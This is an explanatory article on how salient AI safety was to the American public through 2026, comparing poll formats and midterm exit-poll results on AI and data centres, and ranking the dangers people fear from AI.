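# Public attention to AI safety in the 2020s, and which AI companies are scrutinised most over it

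## What public salience means and how it is measured

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. It was a specialist subject until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and pollsters have asked the public about AI's dangers ever since. Most Americans say AI development should slow down, but few mention AI when simply asked what matters to them.

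Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs in a person's judgments. It differs from concern, which is how worried a person is once the subject has come up; support, which is a preference for a particular policy over the alternatives on offer; and attention, which is time spent reading, watching or searching. Survey answers that seem to contradict each other may be measuring different things. For example, a schoolteacher who thinks AI might one day escape human control may support a pause on building stronger systems when a pollster describes one, and may watch a television report on the subject to the end. If she then votes on rents and her mother's hospital bills without thinking of AI or a pause, AI has almost no salience for her, even though her concern is high, she supports a pause and she has paid some attention.

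Many people worry about AI without considering it an important issue. In a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, a quarter of voters thought that humanity could go extinct because of AI and yet did not rank AI as an important issue; 6% put it among their top two. Alec Tyson, a lead pollster at Ipsos, told The Verge in April 2026 that more than 60% of Republicans and of Democrats in his firm's polling wanted AI development to slow down, but that AI and data centres were not among the top concerns people raised unprompted.

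### Important issues and important problems

Political scientists use the word salience loosely. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) calls the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. The usual measure is a question from the 1930s, which the polling firm Gallup still asks, about the most important problem facing the country. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) objects that this question doesn't separate how important an issue is from how much of a problem it is.

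His argument starts from a standard model of voting. On each issue, a voter has a preferred position, S, while actual policy or conditions stand at Q. The gap |S − Q| is the size of the problem. The voter also gives each issue a weight, b, which represents the issue's importance, and the weights add up to 1. The product b × |S − Q| is how important a problem the issue is for that voter, and the "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product.

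Suppose a voter gives living costs a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.3, and conditions fall short of what she wants by 4 points on living costs and 5 on AI. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives 2.0 for living costs and 1.5 for AI, so she names living costs. If inflation eases and the gap on living costs shrinks to 2, its product drops to 1.0 and she names AI instead, even though AI and her view of it haven't changed.

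Wlezien found this pattern in Gallup's answers for 1973 to 2000. He used leading economic indicators to measure trouble in the economy and Americans' net dislike of Russia to measure threats from abroad. Together they accounted for just over 73% of the variance in mentions of economic problems, and about 68% of the variance in mentions of problems that were neither economic nor foreign, the group that would include AI. When the economy worsened, mentions of all other problems fell by about as much as economic mentions rose. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they rest on fewer than thirty yearly readings and a crude proxy in which the figure for dislike of Russia stays at its 1994 level for the last six years. Still, a low or falling share for AI may mean only that prices or wars are more pressing. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not solve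 this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the answers strikingly similar.

The issues people call important may also not guide their votes much. Niemi and Bartels, in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, examined American election surveys from 1979 and 1980 that asked people how important different issues were to them personally. They found that voters gave the issues they called important no more weight than others when choosing between candidates. Repass, in *Measuring Issues*, reports that the issues people name in their own words are related to their vote, but their answers on issues picked by a pollster are not, partly because people guess to avoid looking uninformed. If he is right, the issues people bring up unprompted are the better guide to salience.

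### Question formats

An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) used one to find out which single issue people most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested the format in an experiment and found that, on balance, it picks up people's important concerns. But even the most common answers can have very small shares. In WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, the most common single term, "inflation", came from only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents. A result of 2% or 3% for AI is therefore not as low as it looks. The result also depends on how researchers sort the answers, since they might count "robots taking our jobs" under AI or under unemployment.

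The wording of a survey question strongly affects how often people name a danger that lies mostly in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned about 900 American adults to four versions of the question. When asked the traditional version, about the country today, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. That share was 7% when the question was about the world, 14% when it was about the world in the future, and 25% when it asked for the most serious future problem if nobody did anything to stop it. Mentions of the economy or unemployment fell from 49% to 10% across the same versions. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults found a similar rise in mentions of global warming or the environment, from 2% to 21%.

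Loss of control over AI resembles global warming in this respect, so the traditional question may well understate how seriously people take it. But the longer wording prompts people to think about future catastrophes, which election campaigns seldom do, so the 25% is better evidence of concern than of salience.

Closed questions give respondents a list of answers, which affects what they say. After the 2008 presidential election, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% of people given a list chose the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote, compared with 35% of those asked without one. Among people asked without the list, 43% gave an answer that was not on it, compared with 8% of those who had it. People are therefore unlikely to name an issue that is missing from the list. The questionnaire behind *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political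 Polarization* (2026) offered ten voting issues and "Other", with no entry for AI. Longer lists reduce this problem. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose the biggest issue from 16 options, presented in random order so that no option benefited from always being at the top.

Some pollsters instead use a method called "maxdiff", in which they show people a few issues at a time, ask them to pick the most and least important, and build a ranking from many such choices. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in March 2026 but was rising faster than any other. Such a ranking is useful for comparing issues and tracking them over time, but it cannot show whether people would have thought of AI without the prompt.

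In a rate-each-item format, people rate each issue on a scale without having to choose between issues, so they can call all of them very important, as Kustov and Dennison point out in a 2024 explainer for Good Authority, a political science website. The format can also change how issues rank. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* reported that foreign policy came third when voters volunteered their issues and seventh of nine when they rated a list. Ratings of AI's risks are useful for measuring concern. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) used the same format to measure self-reported attention, asking how closely people pay attention to information on various topics.

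### Who answers and who pays

A probability sample is drawn at random from the population, usually by postal address or telephone number, so researchers can calculate a margin of error. For an opt-in sample, companies recruit volunteers through advertisements and reward websites, then weight their answers to match the population. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data, using 29,937 interviews from June and July 2021. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

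Much of that error seems to have come from people who clicked "Yes" regardless of the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. This habit would inflate measured worry about AI and support for a pause wherever "yes" is the worried answer. Probability panels, however, attract civic-minded people. All three overstated 2020 turnout by 8 or 9 points, and the opt-in samples came closer.

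Problems with opt-in panels have probably grown since 2021. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a sharply critical talk, the American pollster Langer (2026) cites a study that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases across several panels, and in 41% in one. He also repeats the American Association for Public Opinion Research's position that a margin of sampling error is misleading for an opt-in sample. Small differences between two opt-in polls on AI are not worth interpreting. A large shift in one firm's series is more informative if the wording and the kind of people the firm recruits have stayed the same.

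A commissioned poll is one paid for by a group with a position on the question. Blue Rose did its data-centre research for America Is All In, a climate campaign. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticises another of the firm's AI surveys as a Democratic messaging exercise, citing a closing slide about which arguments raise support for Democrats. Such a purpose gives the pollster a reason to test persuasive wording, which can turn a majority into a minority. According to Pew's guide to question writing, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq in January 2003, but 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A poll on pausing AI could shift answers in the same way by first describing extinction or losing a race to China. Such a poll can still show how people respond to an argument, but it is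 weak evidence of what they thought before hearing it.

### News counts and search indexes

Attention can also be measured without asking people about it, for example through news coverage. The classic study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about what the voters saw as the key issues. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts. They took account of each story's prominence as well as the number of stories, and classed a television story as "major" if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the first three. The emphasis on each issue in major stories had a correlation of 0.967 with the emphasis voters gave it.

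This finding led to the theory of agenda-setting, which holds that news media have more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they think of them. McCombs and Shaw noted that their correlations did not prove it. The figure covers one town and a few broad issues, and editors also follow their readers' interests, so the influence may run in either direction. A count of stories about AI safety measures what journalists offered, and only surveys can show whether salience followed.

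Search indexes such as Google Trends track what people search for. Google reports each term's share of searches on a scale where 100 is the highest point in the chosen place and period. The index can therefore show when interest surged, but not how many people searched or whether they did so out of worry or for another reason, such as schoolwork.

### What "AI safety" covers

"AI safety" has several meanings, and surveys often mix them. According to *What the public really thinks about AI*, Gallup found that voters preferred rules for "AI safety and data security" to the fastest possible development by 80% to 9%. That 80% would include both people who fear extinction and people who fear having a password stolen.

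The most distinctive worry among researchers is loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and that nobody can correct them. In its extreme form, this is a fear of human extinction, usually involving superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In cases of misuse, by contrast, the system does what a malicious user wants, such as breaking into a computer network. Other people think first of harm to users, especially children, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself.

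Public concern about AI also extends to jobs and data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Safety specialists tend to treat these as separate subjects, but voters hear a great deal about them. AI may therefore rise on a list of national issues because voters are worried about data centres' effect on electricity bills, rather than about safety. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* cites an early 2026 survey by the firm Cygnal in which 62% of likely voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates and 9% expected the reverse. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a Senate candidate in Ohio who ran an advertisement calling his opponent the "face of data centers". Opinion of AI also varies by subject. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 38% expected a negative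 effect on the American economy over ten years and 19% a positive one, but on medical research 57% were positive and 16% negative.

### Pauses, companies and scrutiny

A pause proposal is a call to stop or slow the development of more capable AI systems, either for a fixed time, as in the 2023 letter, or until a condition is met, such as agreement among scientists that the next step is safe. A respondent who hears only "pause AI" may not realise that today's chatbots would keep running. Agreeing that AI should "slow down" is a much weaker position than supporting a ban.

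Such proposals target frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, makes the Claude models. Google develops Gemini, largely through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its Llama models, which outsiders can download and run themselves. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot available on his social network X.

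Scrutiny is critical attention to a company's safety conduct, and it comes from groups with different aims. Journalists publish critical stories, officials open investigations, and families and rivals sue. Specialists grade companies on their safety practices, and campaigners picket their offices. Surveys measure the public's trust in a company or its net favourability, which is the share of people with a positive view of it minus the share with a negative one. Researchers can count or score each of these separately, but there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, a lawsuit against a failing grade.

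Fame complicates all of these measures. A company with a well-known chatbot will attract more stories and complaints than an obscure one that behaves the same way, and a company as large as Google faces investigations that have nothing to do with AI safety. Coverage may also shape reputations directly. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research moved from the prominence of issues to the images of candidates. It seems reasonable to extend the idea to companies. The news may influence which company people think of when they think of dangerous AI, whatever its safety record.

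## How high AI ranks among political issues

In July 2026 Gallup telephoned 1,200 American adults and asked them to name the most important problem facing the country. About three gave an answer that Gallup filed under "Advancement of computers/technology", the closest category to AI in its published table (Gallup, 2026). In November, 56% of voters in a national exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The gap between these figures is due far more to the different kinds of question the polls asked than to the four months between them.

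### Answers in people's own words

Gallup prints an asterisk when fewer than 0.5% of respondents give a particular answer, which means fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200. The computers and technology category had an asterisk in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it was at 1%. Because of rounding, 1% of a sample that size can mean anywhere from six to seventeen people, so April may have had only one or two more than March.

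Other subjects that matter to Americans also get tiny shares on this question. Gun control and Medicare had asterisks in July too, and the environment, a category that includes climate change, never rose above 1% in those seven months. AI's asterisk is therefore good evidence that it is almost never the first thing people think of, though they may still care about it. In the July poll, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living.

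Gallup's coders may have filed some worries about AI in other rows of the table, such as unemployment or corporate corruption. In July, after weighting, ten people were in the row for unemployment and jobs, five in corporate corruption and 46 in other non-economic problems. If all of them had meant AI, adding the three in the technology row would give a rough ceiling of 64 people, or 5.3% of the sample. Even on that very unlikely assumption, AI would be well behind immigration and about level with race relations. The technology row could also overstate concern about AI, since its label, "Advancement of computers/technology", is broad enough to include complaints about smartphones or social media.

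Pew got a similar result the same month when it asked voters, in an open-ended question, which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Pew Research Center (2026) listed every answer that at least 4% of registered voters gave, and AI was not among them. The cost of living led with 15%, and healthcare had 5%. The survey included 3,554 adults, according to Butler (2026) in *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*. A sample that size can measure small shares fairly well, but because the list stopped at 4%, AI's share could have been anywhere from nearly zero to just under 4%.

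Questions like these mostly capture what comes to mind first. Gallup accepts more than one answer, but its July percentages add up to 133%, so respondents gave only about 1.3 answers on average. Someone who ranks AI fourth among national problems would seldom mention it. For *2026* (2025), AP-NORC asked 1,146 adults from a probability panel in December 2025 to name up to five problems they would like the government to work on in the coming year.

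The extra room makes a big difference to second-tier issues. In AP-NORC's poll 12% mentioned the environment or climate, compared with 1% or less in Gallup's polls over the following months. AI still did not reach the top ten, which ran from immigration at 44% to taxes at 13%. AP-NORC's write-up discusses answers as uncommon as abortion and women's rights, at 4%, but never mentions AI, which suggests but doesn't prove that very few people listed it. AP-NORC used software to classify the answers, had a person check them and then merged them into broader topics, so worries about AI and work may be counted in the 14% for unemployment and jobs.

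The AP-NORC poll also came before most of the campaigning against data centres. Brookings describes a September 2025 survey by the climate news site Heatmap in which the public was evenly split on them. A repeat of AP-NORC's question might find more mentions of AI.

People express far more concern about AI when a pollster raises it. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults that finished on 4 October. Half said they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 48% for people being unable to find work and 21% for the stock market. Many more were very concerned about petrol and energy prices (74%), food and consumer goods (73%) and healthcare costs (69%).

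### The November 2026 midterms

The highest and lowest figures for AI both come from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. The highest came from a voter poll by the research firm SSRS, which surveyed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* says that, in NBC's report of its exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. It also says that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the combined 56% as the share for "AI and data centers", which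 is importantly different from data centres alone.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but "were not the most crucial issue". This is probably not independent confirmation. CBS News (2025) explained that SSRS conducts one poll for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. If this was still true in 2026, the networks were describing the same interviews.

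Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds that Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Buchanan's remark is weaker evidence than a published table with the full question and list of answers, but an October pre-election poll by The New York Times and Siena found a similarly low figure. Fewer than 1% of the electorate in that poll considered AI and data centres the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank.

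Gallup's own midterm poll falls between these extremes. Interviewers read a list of issues in random order and asked how important each would be to the person's vote for Congress, with four possible answers from "extremely important" to "not that important". Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. The Cato Institute notes that AI and data centres ranked tenth of eleven, ahead of only climate change.

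UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* gives the shares of the 1,057 registered voters who called an issue extremely important: 50% each for the economy and healthcare, 47% for the Iran war, about 40% for immigration and 29% for climate change. If Gallup ranked the issues by these shares, the figure for AI, in tenth place, must be between those for climate change (29%) and immigration (about 40%).

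| Poll | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, January to July 2026 | Name the most important problem in their own words | Below 0.5%, except 1% in April |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | Below 4% |
| AP-NORC, December 2025 | List up to five problems for the government | Outside the top ten |
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026, from the Cato Institute | Give the most important issue in their vote | Below 1% (with data centres) |
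| Cygnal, after the election, from Mills | Say what drove their vote | 1%, last |
| Gallup, October 2026, from UA.News and the Cato Institute | Rate each of eleven issues | Tenth; about 29% to 40% "extremely important" (with data centres) |
| NBC exit poll, from Nazzaro and Frazin | Rate the factor's role in their vote | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" (with data centres) |

### Why rating and choosing give such different figures

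AI ranks much higher when a poll asks how much each issue mattered to people's vote than when it asks for the one issue that decided it. In the first poll, 23% marked AI and data centres as crucial, while only 1% in the second named AI as the deciding issue. The same voter can honestly give both answers. For example, a nurse in Ohio might mark AI and data centres as crucial because she dislikes the site planned outside her town, but also mark the cost of living, healthcare, corruption and the state of democracy as crucial. Asked for the one issue that decided her vote, she might say the cost of living. If a hundred voters all answered this way, AI would score 100% on the first question and 0% on the second.

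In Gallup's October results, voters rated an average of about four to five of the eleven issues extremely important, the top category. This average comes from adding up the shares of voters who gave each issue that rating. The five known shares add up to about 216%. The other six must each lie between 29%, the lowest score, and 47%, the score of the third-placed issue, so they add between 174% and 282%, for a total of between 390% and 498%. When people may choose only one issue, the shares can add up to no more than 100%.

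This limit accounts for much of the gap, though not all of it. If voters in the exit poll used "crucial" about as freely as Gallup's respondents used "extremely important", the 23% who called AI and data centres crucial would have had four or five crucial issues each. If they had each picked one of those at random, about 5% of all voters would have picked AI. Cygnal found 1%. This estimate is rough, because the polls used different samples and lists of issues, but it suggests that when people have to choose between AI and other issues they care about, they nearly always choose another issue.

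One reason is probably that competing issues are more immediate. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, describes an October survey that let registered voters pick three issues from a list of 21. In it, 46% chose inflation and only 13% chose the national debt and government spending, in a year when the federal deficit reached $2 trillion. Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute, told Rowland that everyone feels prices, whereas people don't think about government debt in their daily lives. They surely don't think about a future loss of control over AI in their daily lives either. A data centre that raises their electricity bill affects them much more directly, as the price of petrol does.

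The leading issues also leave little room for others. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July poll of 1,100 likely voters, 28% chose threats to democracy as their top issue, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare. Those four made up 84% of the answers, leaving 16% for everything else. Threats to democracy had gained ten points since June while the economy had lost eleven, which fits Wlezien's finding that mentions of one problem rise at the expense of others.

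Rating questions are biased in the other direction. The pollster brings up the subject, so people who haven't thought about AI all week have to score it, and they give up nothing by scoring it high. Some voters may also find it odd to dismiss something that has been all over the news. Journalists then tend to combine the top two categories. NBC's 56%, for example, includes more people who said "major" than "crucial".

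Comparing states gives another reason to doubt that the 56% measures influence on votes. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate seat, made data centres a central part of his campaign. If the question measured the effect of such campaigns, Ohio's figure should be higher than other states'. But according to the Cato Institute, 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. National news may have made the issue equally prominent everywhere, but it seems at least as likely that voters were expressing a general dislike of data centres, regardless of what their state's candidates had said.

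AI ranked near the bottom of national voting issues in 2026 in both kinds of poll. It came last in Cygnal's, where people had to say what drove their vote, and tenth of eleven in Gallup's, where they rated every issue. According to the Cato Institute, it also came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. The percentages differ much more between the two formats than the rankings do, so no particular percentage holds up under both.

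### What a question about "AI and data centers" can measure

Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled if it asks about two things at once but allows only one answer. "AI and data centers" is a clear case. One voter may call it crucial because of his electricity bill, another because a chatbot gave her son dangerous advice, and a third out of fear that nobody will be able to control the next generation of AI systems. A builder who supports data centers because he wants the construction work could also call it crucial. The published 56% would be the same whether everyone in it was thinking of power lines or of human extinction. The combined item will also tend to score higher than either half would alone, because a voter who cares about only one half can still choose it.

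When people explain their views, they mostly cite bills, jobs and distrust of large companies. Mills reports that participants in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the sites would expand surveillance. Telling them that data centres run services such as Netflix and GPS navigation did little to persuade them, since those already worked. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard younger union members worry about the careers they were just starting. Lori Lodes, the president of the campaign group Climate Power, told reporters that the issue "really defined affordability for folks". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and for rising energy prices. He did not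 mention loss of control in those remarks, although his group has a professional interest in AI's dangers.

Views of data centres are linked to views of AI in general. CBS found that most voters think AI will do more harm than good, and that those voters oppose a data centre in their community, whereas voters who expect AI to help society are more open to one. In Ohio, 58% said that AI would hurt society, as did 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. This suggests that the opposition is not only about land and water. But "harm" is just as broad as "AI and data centers", and a voter who expects mass unemployment would give the same answer as one who expects a catastrophe. Pollsters could separate these motives by asking a random half of the sample about data centres and the other half about keeping AI systems under human control. A large difference would show which part of the phrase voters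 were responding to.

The local ballot contests have a similar limit. On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 contests about data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Mills counts 27 measures restricting data centres or expressing opposition to them that voters approved, and 13 proposals to support or ease construction that voters rejected. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review for data centres and other developments. The Free Press Journal reported that, late on election night, another tracker counted 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading, with about a dozen still to be counted.

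Forty out of 41 is a remarkable result, and it came from actual votes rather than survey answers. The measures ranged from outright bans and temporary moratoriums to limits on energy use and purely advisory votes. The contests are a poor sample of the country, because 21 of them were in Ohio and such questions tend to reach the ballot in places where people are already arguing about a project. They also resemble a closed survey question, since even a voter who has never thought about data centres is asked to say yes or no. The results are strong evidence of what people prefer when asked, and the contests show that some residents or officials cared enough to put the question on the ballot. They provide little evidence of how much weight the average voter gives data centres when choosing a member of Congress, and they don't measure concern about losing control of AI.

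### Whether AI moved votes

Several journalists and campaigners said AI played a large part in the Democrats' victory. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, while well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control had all included a hard line on data centres in their platforms. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute went furthest, telling Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump.

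The best evidence that AI matters to voters is how politicians behave, because they can lose their jobs if they misjudge what voters want. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would be most important to voters in November, and only 6% included AI or data centres, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Later in the year Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, Brown's opponent in Ohio. In August Cygnal's *Poll* (2026) named data centres among the forces shaping the midterm electorate, along with turnout, populism, distrust and economic frustration,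 but the same firm later found that AI was driving 1% of votes.

Politicians can misread the public, and they often respond to whoever is loudest. Mamo saw Abbott's change of mind as a sign of mounting resistance but admitted that he hadn't seen the governor's private polling. The reversal also gave voters less reason to vote against Abbott over data centres. In Wlezien's model, an issue counts for more the further conditions are from what a voter wants. But a choice between two candidates also depends on how far apart they are. If both promise to stop new data centres, a voter who cares strongly about the issue has less reason to prefer either. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, seems to have understood this, since she spent part of the campaign telling Texans that his pause existed "in name only".

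The Cato Institute points out that people who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to vote Democratic in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi. This tells us very little on its own, because Saad found that Democrats gave most issues greater importance than Republicans did, so Democrats will be overrepresented among people who call almost any issue crucial. Opposition to a local data centre is similarly hard to interpret. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but CBS found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so other things mattered more to them.

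A Hart Research poll for Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The poll has the same weakness, since a party can have a large advantage on an issue that hardly anyone votes on, and its sponsor has an interest in the result.

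Yao's idea that the election was a referendum on AI looks wrong, because the broader explanations of the result don't need AI. CBS News (2026), drawing on its exit poll, called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and traced the swing to inflation and frustration with the economy. ABC's analysis, carried by The Pulse of NH as *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*, found that three quarters of voters rated the economy negatively and that this group favoured Democrats by 40 points. Some 43% said they meant their vote to express opposition to Trump, and 96% of them voted for a Democrat. Neither account mentions AI. Analysts choose what to write about, so the omission isn't proof, but majorities this large on Trump and prices leave little for AI to explain.

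Cygnal's 1% could also understate AI's effect, because it counts only people for whom AI was the main reason, and an issue can tip an undecided voter without being her main reason. Even 1% can matter in a close race. If three quarters of those voters chose the same party, they would add half a percentage point to its lead. A larger effect is most plausible in Ohio, where the candidates differed and Brown could connect data centres to household bills. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among their concerns.

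The best test of whether data centres changed votes would be to check whether Democrats who campaigned on them gained noticeably more support than similar Democrats who didn't, in places that had voted alike before. National exit polls can't be used for this because they mostly record what people who had already chosen a party thought about a list of topics. For now, AI probably changed few votes in the country as a whole, though it could plausibly have been a major factor in a handful of state races where "AI" mostly meant electricity bills and new buildings. Neither conclusion relies on evidence that concern about AI safety decided votes.

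## What people fear from AI, and where loss of control ranks

Much of the rise in Americans' unease about AI happened while few of them had used a chatbot. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, when only 18% of adults used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share was again 52% in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults from Pew's probability panel, while 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited.

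Among adults under 30, however, concern kept rising. In 2021, 31% were concerned, a smaller share than in the country as a whole. The figure rose to 39% in 2024, according to Anadolu's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026), to 47% in 2025, according to Tynes, in *Pew*, and to 55% by June 2026. This group is only about a fifth of adults, so its 16-point rise since 2024 adds about three points to the national total, and a small fall among older people could cancel that out.

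### Whether 2026 was a new high

In two other survey series, Americans warmed to AI for a while and then returned to about where they had started. In surveys for Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. "Good" led by one point in June 2023, by 20 points in July 2025 and by one point again that December.

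Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the sharpest rise on record. In March 2026, 55% of 1,397 adults interviewed by telephone said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Part of this 11-point rise may be a rebound, because the comparison starts in the year when the other two series were at their most favourable. The share of people with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, a larger change than the fall from 38% to 34% in the share expecting more good than harm.

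Fear of job losses did reach new highs. Gallup found that 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in a year. In Pew's, the share expecting fewer jobs over twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The three firms used different wording and methods but all found an increase, which makes this the best-supported change in what Americans fear from AI since 2023.

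In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% of people said AI does more harm than good, and 39% did in Gallup's. The difference is probably mainly because Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose. That option apparently attracted even more optimists than pessimists, since only 9% told Gallup that AI does more good than harm, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's poll. Gallup's lower figure for harm is therefore not evidence that the public is more optimistic.

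The subject of the question also affects the answers. Gallup asked about society in general, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life. Americans usually expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% expected a negative effect on society over twenty years and 31% expected one on themselves. In October 2025, 48.6% of the 2,519 adults surveyed by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) called AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% called it that risky for the average American.

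### The ranking of dangers

An October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos gives the most useful ranking for comparing extinction with everyday harms. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from its probability panel between 9 and 13 October, with a margin of error of 2 points. Several questions went to only half the sample, with a margin of 2.8 points, according to the full release, which The Pulse of NH carried under the same title.

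| Danger from the growth of AI | All adults seeing a "high risk" | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
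| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Job losses and the loss of independent decisions are only three points apart, so their order is uncertain. Extinction is clearly last, 21 points behind inequality.

"High risk" may cover more than one answer. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech account of the poll in iDNES.cz, describes the job-loss figure as people who saw a "high or very high" risk. *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, uses the same phrase for extinction. If these accounts are right, the 33% combines the top two points of a scale, and fewer than 33% chose the highest.

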